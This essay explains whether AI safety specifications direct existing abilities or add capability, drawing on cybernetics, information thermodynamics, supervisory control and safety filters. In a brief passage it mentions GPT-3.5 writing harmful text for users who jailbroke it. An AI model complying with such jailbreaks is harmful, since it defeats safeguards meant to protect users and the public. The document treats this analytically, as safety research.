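# Whether safety specifications can steer AI systems without adding capability of their own

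## What it means for a specification to add capability

A safety specification is a statement of what an AI system should aim at or must not do. It can be a mathematical formula, a list of rules in plain English, a set of graded examples or a test that a computer runs. Engineers steered machines with such statements long before AI, and developers of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) now do the same. It is disputed whether a specification only directs abilities the system already has or sometimes adds new ones too.

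Much safety policy depends on whether specifications add capability. In April 2025, more than a hundred participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to settle research priorities. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), limits its subject to work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It adds that rival developers can share certain safety advances, much as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety, because those advances give a competitor little edge. If specifications add no capability, work on them can proceed without making AI more powerful, and the case for sharing it is easy to make. Otherwise, a laboratory that publishes a better way to specify behaviour may also reveal part of how to build a stronger system.

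A specification can contain objectives, which state what to aim at, and constraints, which state what to avoid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a safety specification as a mathematical description of acceptable effects. It separates the specification from a world model, which predicts what the system's actions will lead to, and a verifier, which checks those predictions against the specification. A specification does nothing by itself. For example, a ban on harming people has no effect until something can predict which actions would harm them. Guidance is the influence a specification has on behaviour once something applies it. The base system is the system before the specification is applied. Control engineers call it the plant, and for language models it is usually the pre-trained model, which has learned to predict text and has had no further training.

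The boundary of the base system is partly a matter of choice. Song and colleagues point out that an external filter against questions about bioweapons falls under different branches of safety research depending on whether the filter counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define the model narrowly, as the mathematical function that training produces. They treat filters, standing instructions and the procedure for picking words as background conditions. They admit that this choice is largely conventional. It still affects what counts as added capability, because an ability that belongs to the filter is an addition under their definition but not under one that includes the filter.

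### Capability and propensity

What a system does depends on both its abilities and its inclinations. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally define capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, for example, usually declined to write harmful text but wrote it for users who "jailbroke" it with prompts designed to get around its training. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues conclude that the model had the ability all along and a propensity not to use it.

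Specifications seem to change a system's propensities, and the view that they add no capability starts from there. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats controlling an AI's objectives, capabilities and circumstances as separate approaches to safety. The orthogonality thesis is the more general philosophical claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

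The trouble is that propensities also affect how well a system performs. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It assigns people badly, although it could find the best allocation if those factors were absent. Their model of success on a task is a product of two S-shaped curves:

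P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's position on a propensity scale, such as risk aversion, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task. The number a sets how steeply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the standard one for capability, in which more is always better. Too much of a propensity can hurt as well as too little. One of the paper's test questions offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a system that is too timid or too reckless picks the wrong option.

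An instruction to go by expected value could therefore raise an overly cautious system's score without improving its arithmetic. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models towards either extreme of a propensity, on questions they had made easy so that lack of ability would not affect the results. The propensities they estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. A rise in test scores after guidance is thus weak evidence of new ability. The distinction is less clear outside such purpose-built tests, and Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) concede in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that capabilities are sometimes hard to separate from propensities.

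### Reach, reliability and resources

"Can do" has at least three meanings, and a specification may add to capability in one of them without changing it in the others.

Reach is the set of outcomes a system can produce at all, however unlikely each is. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from its vocabulary, with equal odds. UNIFORM could give any reply that a language model with the same vocabulary could give, so its reach is enormous. But with 50,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing a particular 100-token reply is about one in 10^470, and Harding and Sharadin hold that UNIFORM is able to do very little. They define a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried", using quotation marks to avoid any claim about intentions.

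Reliability is the probability that a system produces a wanted outcome within a stated budget of attempts, time or computation. The definition needs a budget because a program that succeeds once in a thousand tries is of little use to someone with one try, but good enough for someone who has a million tries and can recognise success. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) similarly defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol".

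In practice, a model's reach is hard to measure except through its reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them. Tasks with a negligible probability form a "null set", and tasks count as feasible when the probability is far enough above zero for the model to solve them reliably with finite computation. The cut-off for "negligible" comes from sampling. If 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/128, or 2.3%, with 95% confidence. This is a sensible working rule, but it cannot show that an outcome is outside a model's reach, because a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts would still fail all 128 about 28% of the time.

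Resources are the energy, computation or trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that a system draws on to act. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a chatbot in cold storage, which keeps its trained abilities but cannot chat until someone loads it onto a computer. In their second example, a language model that cannot add six-digit numbers can still deliver the sum if it has web access and finds a calculator. They call what a system's surroundings make available "affordances", and they count guardrails, the restrictions developers place around a system, among the things that determine affordances. On their account, a guardrail narrows what the system can do in its present setting but does not change its "absolute capabilities", a notion close to reach.

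### A machine with ten outputs

A small example shows how a specification can add capability in one of the three senses but not in another. Each time it runs, a machine produces one of ten outputs, all equally likely whatever it produced before. One output is correct, four are harmful and five are useless. The machine's owner adds a constraint, "no harmful outputs", and a filter that recognises harmful outputs without error.

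Suppose the filter blocks every harmful output and returns nothing in its place. The user still gets the correct output on 10% of requests, but gets no output on requests that would have produced a harmful one.

Suppose instead that the filter blocks a harmful output and makes the machine draw again until something harmless appears. Six equally likely outputs can get through, and one is correct, so success per delivered output rises to 1/6, or 16.7%. Each draw passes the filter with probability 6/10, so a delivery takes 10/6, or 1.67, draws on average. Success per draw is therefore 16.7% divided by 1.67, which is the original 10%.

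| Arrangement | Correct | Harmful | Useless | Nothing | Average draws | Correct per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 10% |
| Block and return nothing | 10% | 0% | 50% | 40% | 1 | 10% |
| Block and draw again | 16.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 1.67 | 10% |

The specification does not let the machine produce any output it could not produce without it. It does make each delivery more likely to be correct, but this requires extra draws, which use resources. With a limit of one draw, the gain disappears. With a limit of two, the chance of a correct delivery is 14%, and with three it is 15.6%. Whether the specification has added capability therefore depends on whether results are measured per delivery or per unit of electricity, and both measures are valid.

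The example makes two assumptions that favor the filter. The first is that the filter never makes a mistake. If it accidentally blocked the correct output, success would drop to zero. This would be an extreme case of what researchers call an alignment tax, the loss of performance that comes with making a system safer. The second is that information about which outputs are harmful is already available, when a real filter has to get it from somewhere.

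Some writers define "capability" so that meeting a specification counts as one, which means that anything that makes a system meet a specification adds capability by definition. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a paper from the company Superficial Labs, defines capability as the reliable satisfaction of explicit, context-dependent requirements, and calls the power to solve open-ended problems "intelligence" instead. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) had already described a capability as, roughly, a fine-grained specification of the behaviour one expects from a model. The bare machine satisfies "no harmful outputs" 60% of the time. The filter that returns nothing raises that to 100%, a gain of 40 points, but the user is no more likely to get a correct answer. This definition is useful when compliance matters, as it does for a hospital that needs a model to recommend only approved drugs.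 But it can't be used to determine whether safety work makes AI more powerful.

"Reliability" also has a competing meaning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use it for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they regard all four as independent of raw capability. One of their measures of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds. They count compliance with constraints as part of safety. They deliberately measure what Ball calls capability separately from raw capability.

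### How a specification can act

The filter works by removing options, which is the simplest thing a specification can do. It needs no cooperation or understanding from the machine.

Setting a goal is different, because a goal affects only a system that has some means of pursuing it. The ten-output machine draws at random, so giving it the goal of producing the correct output changes nothing. A system that plans or searches can act on the same goal.

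A language model can also read a specification as text and apply it, and that text may contain information the model lacks. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model with no offensive hacking ability whose standing instructions include the manual for a hacking tool. The system as a whole may then be able to do what the model alone could not. Real instructions often mix what to do with how to do it, which weakens the objection that a manual is no longer a specification.

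A specification can also be used to test finished candidates. *Specifications* (2024) separates a statement of what a task should accomplish from a statement of how to check that a solution accomplishes it. In ordinary software, the first is a requirements document and the second is a set of tests. A verifier that applied such a check to the ten-output machine and let only the correct output through would always deliver a correct answer, after ten draws on average.

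Finally, a specification can shape training. Developers use it to choose the examples a model learns from, or to score its attempts and reinforce the good ones. Ball complains that guardrails "filter without teaching" and proposes training as the remedy. In the ten-output machine, training would change the odds so that the correct output came up on, say, nine draws in ten without a filter. The guidance and the base system would then be in the same weights, and developers could tell how much the specification had contributed only by comparing the machine before and after training.

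## Energy and information in steering

The idea that guidance directs a system without adding anything to it is older than AI. It was familiar in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which took shape in the 1940s. A helmsman can steer a ship with one hand while engines of many thousand horsepower drive it, and the steering does not make the ship more powerful. If a safety specification works like the ship's wheel, it seems to follow that it does not make an AI system more capable.

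In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener contrasts two branches of electrical engineering. Power engineers care mainly about economy of energy, while communication engineers care about reproducing a signal accurately. The distinction does not depend on the size of the current, because communication engineers also work on machinery strong enough to swing heavy gun turrets. His examples of signals include the turn of a ship's wheel, which the angle of the rudder must reproduce, and the tap of a telegraph key. Both take some energy, but tapping the key harder does not improve the message.

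The anthropologist Gregory Bateson made a similar point by comparing a kicked stone with a kicked dog. The stone moves with the energy of the kick, while the dog may run away or bite using energy from its food. The blog post *batesons criteria for mind* (2025) lists his conditions for calling something a mind, a word he applied even to thermostats. Two of them are that differences trigger the interactions between the mind's parts and that the mind has "collateral energy", meaning energy from a source other than the trigger. In a heating system, a gap between the actual and desired temperature closes a switch, and the furnace supplies the heat.

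Bateson's example also suggests why many people think that guidance only brings out what is already there, since kicking a stone will not make it bite. The comparison with energy is exact enough to check, and physicists have worked out what a signal can and cannot add.

### A force that does no work

Mechanics has a pure case of steering. An object of mass m and velocity v has kinetic energy K = ½m(v · v). If a force F acts on it, the kinetic energy changes at the rate

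dK/dt = m v · (dv/dt) = v · F

When the force is always perpendicular to the velocity, v · F is zero, so the kinetic energy and speed stay constant while the direction changes. A magnetic field acts on a moving charged particle exactly this way. A rudder does so only roughly, because it also causes drag.

Steering does change the set of places the object can reach. If a boat travels at 10 metres per second for one minute with its rudder locked, it ends up at a single point 600 metres ahead. If it could turn as sharply as needed, it could end up anywhere within 600 metres of the start, an area of about 1.13 square kilometres. A real boat can reach less of that area, because the largest sideways force available sets a minimum turning radius of mv²/F. With a sideways acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared, the radius is 50 metres, and the boat cannot reach a point 600 metres behind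 its start within the minute.

Steering lets the boat reach more places without adding to its resources. The extra reach comes from the rudder rather than the destination, since a boat whose rudder swung about at random could also end up at any of those places. If they were all equally likely, its chance of finishing within 10 metres of a particular buoy would be 1 in 3,600. A helmsman who knows where the buoy is, and can see where the boat is heading, gets there nearly every time. Picking out one patch of water among 3,600 takes log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8, bits of information. The destination therefore adds reliability once somebody steers by it, but neither it nor the rudder adds energy.

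### The Szilard engine

The boat's energy was in a useful form from the start. Information can also make energy usable that would otherwise do no work.

The air in a room contains a great deal of heat, but the second law of thermodynamics rules out an engine that runs in a cycle and turns heat from a single temperature into work. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being, later called Maxwell's demon, that seemed to get around this. It watches individual molecules and opens a small door for fast ones in one direction and slow ones in the other, until one side is hotter than the other. Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to one molecule and one bit in 1929. Sagawa and Ueda (2012), in *Information Thermodynamics*, go through his engine step by step:

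1. A single molecule bounces around in a box. The walls exchange heat with surroundings at temperature T.
2. An operator slides a barrier into the middle. The molecule is now in the left or the right half, with a probability of ½ each.
3. The operator measures which half it is in, and gains one bit.
4. The operator lets the barrier move slowly towards the empty half. The molecule pushes it along, and the barrier can lift a weight as it goes.
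5. When the barrier reaches the end, the molecule has the whole box again and the cycle can restart.

A gas of one molecule exerts a pressure of kT/V, where V is its volume and k is Boltzmann's constant. The work it does while expanding from half the box to the whole box is therefore

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The energy comes from the warm walls, which replace what the molecule loses each time it pushes the barrier. The measurement provides the direction in which the barrier should move, but adds no energy to the molecule. An operator who guesses the direction instead gains nothing on average, because a wrong guess means doing work to compress the gas.

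An imperfect measurement still lets the operator extract work. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, the operator gains the most on average by stopping the barrier when the molecule's supposed side fills 90% of the box. A right reading then yields 0.588 kT and a wrong one loses 1.609 kT, for an average gain of 0.368 kT. This is 53% of the gain from a perfect measurement, and exactly kT times the mutual information between the reading and the molecule's position. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is 0.53 bits, or 0.368 in the natural units (nats) that physicists use, where one bit is 0.693 nats.

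The same relation holds for any engine of this kind. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, prove that the work anyone can extract at a single temperature obeys

W ≤ −ΔF + kT · I

Here ΔF is the change in the engine's free energy, the part of its energy that is available for work, and I is the mutual information in nats. Without the last term, this is the ordinary second law. The last term is the most that measurement can add, and the Szilard engine reaches that limit.

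### The cost of the record

At the end of the cycle the box is back in its original state, but the operator still has a record that reads "left" or "right". The operator has to erase this record before using the memory again. Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which is exactly what the engine gained.

Physicists disagreed for decades about whether measurement or erasure requires the energy. Szilard and Léon Brillouin thought it was measurement. Charles Bennett described a memory that could make the measurement without using energy, and attributed the requirement to erasure. Sagawa and Ueda show that the split depends on the design of the memory. If its two states are not physically equivalent, the energy needed for either step can be arbitrarily small, but the two steps together always need at least kT · I. Sagawa's *Second law, entropy production, and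 reversibility in thermodynamics of information* (2017) adds that the second law holds at each step separately, before any erasure, as long as the entropy balance includes the mutual information between engine and demon.

The engine and demon together therefore never produce work from nothing. The engine alone still does something it could not do before, and Sagawa and Ueda stress that the work spent on the demon need not flow into the engine. Whether the information added anything depends on whether the system includes the demon. Engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether a safety filter is part of a model.

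### Information engines in the laboratory

Sagawa and Ueda describe an experiment with a particle 300 nanometres across in water at room temperature. An electric field gave the particle an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, and a camera located it every 40 milliseconds. When random jostling carried the particle far enough up, a computer switched the field so that the energy peak ahead became a low point. With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between measurement and response, the particle gained on average 0.062 kT more free energy than the switching put in as work. The measurements supplied 0.22 nats of information, so the efficiency was 28%. When the delay exceeded the roughly 10 milliseconds the particle needs to settle, it moved down the staircase instead.

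A version with a single electron comes closer to Szilard's design. In *Experimental study of mutual information in a Maxwell Demon*, Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014) joined two metal islands, each a few thousandths of a millimetre long, by a junction that an electron can cross, and cooled them to 0.1 kelvin. At the start of each cycle, the electron has the same energy on either island. A detector finds which island the electron is on, and the apparatus quickly lowers the electron's energy there. It then slowly makes the two energies equal again. During this slow step, heat from the surroundings sometimes lifts the electron to the higher level, which yields net work.

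Koski's team varied the share of wrong readings between 2% and 13% by changing the noise in the signal. As errors became rare, the work extracted per cycle approached about 70% of the kT ln 2 that an ideal Szilard engine would give. They also define a feedback efficiency, the work divided by kT · I, which counts only the information the controller received. This efficiency stayed almost constant at the lowest error rates, so the yield there depended mainly on the quality of the measurement.

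Delay mattered in this experiment too. About 15 milliseconds passed between measurement and response, and by the experimenters' formula the electron had a 4% chance of moving in that time. A wrong response required about 4.3 kT of extra work, roughly nine times the average gain from a cycle.

### A pump made of barriers

In these engines the controller changes the forces on a particle. But *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (Cao and Feito, 2008) analyses a theoretical pump whose controller only blocks movement. A particle hops at random along a row of sites while a force pulls it to the left. Whenever it hops past the next barrier position on its right, the controller raises a barrier behind it. The barriers never push the particle, and the controller puts no energy into it.

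The particle still moves against the force, storing energy it takes from the surrounding heat. If there is one site between barriers and each hop to the right requires energy kT, the particle advances in 27% of time steps. The efficiency, which is the ratio of the energy stored to kT times the information used, is then at most 46%. Cao and Feito point out that a controller that raised barriers without observing the particle could not move it against the force.

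The pump shows that a constraint can add ability. The barriers don't let the particle climb higher than it otherwise could, since a particle without them sometimes drifts upwards too, but they make the climb reliable and turn heat that was already present into stored energy. The rule "never go back" has this effect only because something observes when the particle has moved forward.

### How far a controller can narrow the outcome

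Work is a special case. A more general question is how much a controller can reduce uncertainty about what a system will do. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure that uncertainty by entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. Ten equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has zero. ΔH is the amount by which control lowers the entropy.

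They compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, like a traffic light on a timer. A closed-loop controller measures first, like a traffic light that detects waiting cars. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_open is the best a blind controller could achieve and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's. Each bit that the controller learns can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

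The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. Touchette and Lloyd enlarge the system to include the controller and its environment, which they call B together. The whole is then closed and its total entropy cannot change. If primes mark the values after control, conservation gives

ΔH = ΔH_B − I(X′;B′) + I(X;B)

where ΔH_B is the entropy that B gains. For a blind controller, the last term is zero. A measurement makes it positive, and that is the only new contribution.

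The first example is a single bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The controller can leave the bit alone or flip it. If it doesn't know the bit's value, neither action reduces the entropy, because a random bit is just as random after a flip, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that knows the value can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. It gains one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. If its reading is wrong 10% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy, the same as for the Szilard engine with that error rate.

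If the controller has a third action, "reset to 0", it can remove the whole bit of entropy without any information about the state. Touchette and Lloyd note that information was necessary only because the original actions were non-dissipative, meaning that they never merge two states into one. How much information helps a controller therefore depends on which actions the system allows.

Their second example is chaotic. The logistic map is the rule

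xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

where x lies between 0 and 1. For certain values of r, nearby starting points move apart quickly. A small interval of possible positions grows on average by a factor of 2^λ per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent in bits. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke had devised a way to hold such a system near a target x* by changing r slightly at each step, in proportion to xₙ − x*. A blind controller can't do this. If every available value of r makes the interval grow, the best it can do is choose the one with the smallest exponent, so uncertainty still rises by λ_min bits per step. To stop the growth, a controller has to learn at least λ_min bits per step. At r = 4 the exponent is exactly 1, so holding x within an interval of 0.01 under actions with that exponent requires measuring it to within 0.005 each time.

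Cao and Feito extend the entropy analysis to many control steps and find that repeated measurements reduce entropy less when they overlap, because only information not already implied by earlier control actions reduces it further.

The theorem does not cover whether an outcome is good, so the goal has to come from elsewhere. A controller that turns every bit into 1 removes as much entropy as one that turns every bit into 0, even if 0 was the goal. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as a prerequisite for control and accept that control takes more than that.

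### The price of holding a system steady

Many systems need continual correction because noise keeps pushing them away from where they should be. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on how fast a controller must receive information to keep such a system in place. The limit is the passive entropy rate, which is the rate at which the system's entropy would start to rise if the control were switched off.

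Their simplest case is a bit that noise flips at a fixed rate in both directions, while a controller tries to keep it at 0. If ρ is the share of time that the bit is 0 and γ is the flip rate, the controller needs at least

(2ρ − 1) γ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

nats per unit of time. In bits per average interval between flips, the formula gives:

| Share of time in the right state | Minimum information |
|---|---|
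| 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 0.49 bits |
| 90% | 2.5 bits |
| 99% | 6.5 bits |
| 99.9% | 9.9 bits |

A more reliable controller therefore needs more information, and a perfectly reliable one would need an infinite amount. The controller that needs the least information sometimes flips a bit that was already right. A controller that never made this mistake would need more information to achieve the same result.

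An older result, the Data Rate Theorem, gives the information rate needed to stabilise an unstable system. It provides no useful limit for a system that is already stable but noisy, and it does not show what greater precision requires. The bound from Leighton's group covers both.

One of their applications is almost pure steering. A microbe tries to move towards food. It swims at the same speed however well it steers, and it controls only its heading, which random turning keeps disturbing. Without information, it makes no progress on average. When progress is slow, their bound implies that the information needed grows with the square of the speed towards the food, so doubling that speed takes four times the information. The paper cites an estimate that real bacteria manage with about a hundredth of a bit per second.

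Another application is an information engine that lifts a tiny bead against gravity by moving a laser trap whenever the bead happens to jump upwards. The second law alone would allow the engine to reach its maximum power at a finite information rate. Leighton and his co-authors derive a tighter limit, under which the power levels off as information increases. With the parameters of the experiment they analyse, the formula gives a ceiling of about 680 kT per second, however much information the controller has. Getting from 90% to 99% of that ceiling takes at least eleven times as much information. The ceiling depends on how heavy the bead is and how fast it settles in the trap, both of which are properties of the base system.

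### Whether capability behaves like energy

Inferring "guidance supplies no capability" from "guidance supplies no energy" requires the rarely stated premise that capability, like energy, can increase in one place only if it comes in from another. For energy this is a law of physics, so a signal that brings no energy into a system cannot raise the system's energy, but no such law is known for capability.

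There are good reasons to doubt that capability is conserved the way energy is. Someone can give away a manual and keep a copy, which is impossible with a joule of energy. When the language model in Sharkey and colleagues' example gains hacking ability from a manual, nobody else loses any, and the same file could be given to a thousand models.

Energy is also the wrong measure of whether a text adds capability. A page of 2,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 16,000 bits. At kT ln 2 per bit and room temperature, those bits correspond to less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. That amount is negligible, and it is the same whether the page contains a nursery rhyme or instructions for an attack, but only the instructions could make a reader more dangerous.

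The analogy is more plausible if the counterpart of energy in AI is computation and trained weights, since a written rule contains neither. This version fits the machine with ten equally likely outputs, whose filter improved each delivery only by using extra draws. But it shows only that a rule adds no resources. The boat used the same fuel with or without a destination, yet the helmsman's knowledge raised the chance of finding the buoy from 1 in 3,600 to near certainty. In the Szilard engine, information even lets the engine use a resource that was already present but useless before.

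Touchette and Lloyd's theorem offers a better comparison than conservation of energy. It allows guidance to add something, up to a limit that depends on the available actions and on what the controller learns. A written rule such as "no harmful outputs" contains no information about which output the machine has just produced. A filter gets that information by inspecting the output, so the filter may be responsible for much of what the rule appears to contribute. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, also from cybernetics, sets a related limit on regulators.

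The theorem does not apply directly to language models. It requires a list of the system's possible states, their probabilities and the effect of each action, and nobody has such a list for a model that writes essays and computer programs. A bit of entropy also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of skill. One bit may represent the choice between two harmless synonyms or between a working program and a broken one. The physics therefore doesn't determine how much a given specification adds to a model. But it does show that one can't conclude a specification adds nothing just because it supplies no energy or computing power.

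## Constraints that remove options: supervisors, safety filters and shields

Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, comes close to proving that a constraint adds nothing. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed it in the 1980s for systems whose behaviour consists of separate events, such as a valve opening or a conveyor belt starting. The system being controlled, called the plant, generates these events. A supervisor tracks past events and can disable some of those that might come next, but the plant determines which of the remaining events occurs.

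*Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (Felli, Yadav and Sardina, 2016) illustrates supervisory control theory with an industrial machine. A user can switch the machine on, operate it and switch it off. While it is on, it may break down, and someone then has to repair or dismantle it. The breakdown is uncontrollable, meaning that no supervisor can disable it. All the other events are controllable.

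The plant's language, L, is the set of all event sequences it can generate. A specification K is the part of that set that the designers accept. The specification is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

where K̄ contains the sequences in K together with all their beginnings, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. In other words, if the plant has behaved acceptably so far and an uncontrollable event follows, the result must still be acceptable.

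A ban on dismantling the machine passes this test because the supervisor can disable that event, but a ban on breakdowns fails because the machine can break down whenever it is on. Every specification has a largest controllable part, which gives the most permissive supervisor that can enforce the specification. For the ban on breakdowns, that supervisor disables the "on" event, so the machine never runs.

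Whatever a supervisor disables, the plant generates only sequences it could have generated alone. The supervisor therefore can't expand what the plant can do, and it provides no resources, but it can affect reliability. Suppose half of a machine's breakdowns end with it being dismantled. Once the supervisor disables dismantling, repair is the only option left, although the supervisor supplies neither spare parts nor a mechanic.

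### Forcing an event

Many real machines wait for commands instead of generating events spontaneously. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) therefore lets the supervisor force certain events, so that they happen before anything else can. In one example, a pedestrian can hurry across a street ahead of a slow car or give up on crossing. A supervisor can force a plane to land but can't prevent it from landing, because every plane has to land eventually.

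If the supervisor can force the industrial machine's "operate" and "off" commands, it can always issue one of them before a breakdown. The ban on breakdowns, which previously required leaving the machine off, then allows unlimited use. This assumes that a forced command always takes effect before the breakdown, which is optimistic for real machinery.

Even with forcing, the plant produces no new sequences, because Reniers and Cai define the supervised behaviour as part of what the plant could already do. But the supervisor now does more than remove options. It makes choices that the original theory left to the plant, so it can guarantee a sequence that used to happen only by luck.

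### The best of fewer options

A simple inequality explains why removing options seems unable to help. Let A be a set of options, A′ a smaller set taken from it, and r(a) the value of option a. Then

max r(a) over A′ ≤ max r(a) over A

because the best option in A′ was also available in A. The same is true if the options are whole plans or policies.

The inequality concerns the best available option, which a system might not choose. The machine with ten outputs chose at random, so a filter that made it draw again after a rejected output raised the share of its deliveries that succeeded, even though its best output stayed the same.

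The inequality also assumes that an option keeps its value when other options are removed. This is reasonable for a machine working alone, but it can fail when people respond to the constraint.

### Barrier functions

Many systems move continuously, so a supervisor can't control them by enabling and disabling separate events. Engineers often constrain such systems with a control barrier function, h, which is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A controller keeps the system safe if it always satisfies

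dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but the permitted rate falls to zero as h approaches zero.

A safety filter applies this condition to the commands of an ordinary controller, which may have been designed without safety in mind. Matias and Silvestre (2026), in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard method. If the ordinary controller wants the command u_d, the filter finds the command u that solves

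minimise ½‖u − u_d‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve many times per second. If the desired command satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the closest command that satisfies it.

A cart on a track makes a good example. Its position is x, its velocity equals the command u, and there is a wall at x = 1. The safety margin is h = 1 − x, so dh/dt = −u. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

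u ≤ 1 − x

At x = 0.5, the filter reduces a command of 2 to 0.5. It leaves commands of 0.3 and −2 unchanged. The −2 command moves the cart away from the wall.

If the controller keeps demanding a velocity of 2, the filtered cart's position after t seconds is x = 1 − 0.5e^(−t), so it approaches the wall without ever touching it. It takes 3.9 seconds to reach x = 0.99, while an unfiltered cart gets there in just under a quarter of a second and then hits the wall. Since 0.99 is a safe position, much of this delay comes from the filter's design rather than from the rule against hitting the wall. With α(h) = 4h, the limit becomes u ≤ 4(1 − x), and the cart reaches 0.99 in just under one second. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes steeper settings like this as less restrictive but more short-sighted.

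Filters can also cause movement. Suppose the wall is 0.5 away and moves towards the cart at a speed of 1. The margin now shrinks even if the cart stands still, and the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A cart commanded to stay put will back away at a speed of 0.5. The filter has replaced the controller's command with its own, much like a supervisor forcing an event. The motor still provides the power, and the filter needs the wall's speed as an input. Matias and Silvestre handle obstacles with uncertain motion by calculating a region that is certain to contain each obstacle.

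### How filters can cause new problems

A filter changes each command as little as possible, but it can greatly change the system's overall behaviour. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) begins with a controller that brings a system to its target from any starting point. With a filter added, the same system may come to rest somewhere else, circle forever or move off without limit.

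A robot can get stuck at an unwanted resting point when it heads straight for a target and a round pillar stands directly in its way. As the robot nears the pillar, the filter removes the part of the command that points towards the pillar. The whole command points that way, so nothing is left and the robot stops. A slight sideways push would free it, because the remaining part of the command would then carry it around the pillar.

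Chen and colleagues explain that when the safe region has a hole in it, designers can do no better than one such unstable resting point. Other combinations of controller and filter create stable resting points, to which the robot returns after a small push. To avoid these, Chen and colleagues adjust the controller and filter together, using simulated journeys to score each combination. In their obstacle-avoidance examples, this removed stable resting points while keeping the system safe.

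Choi and colleagues study a different failure. A barrier function may describe only part of a system's state, and the rest can grow without limit even when the filter enforces its constraint perfectly. For example, someone balancing a broom on one hand has to keep moving the hand to stay under the broom. If a filter stops the hand at a line on the floor, the constraint is satisfied but the broom falls. They derive conditions under which the whole state stays bounded, and warn that designers need to check these conditions before relying on a filter.

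These failures go beyond the loss of performance that the inequality allows for. The robot could have reached its target safely by going around the pillar, so the constraint did not require it to stop. The filter made the system perform worse than the best safe behaviour.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more. An untrained agent usually chooses badly, so a constraint may help it even though it can't raise the maximum reward the agent could earn.

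*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a component called a shield between the agent and its environment. One version gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The other lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A program builds the shield from a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The program treats the task as a game between the agent and the environment, and the shield allows only actions after which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.

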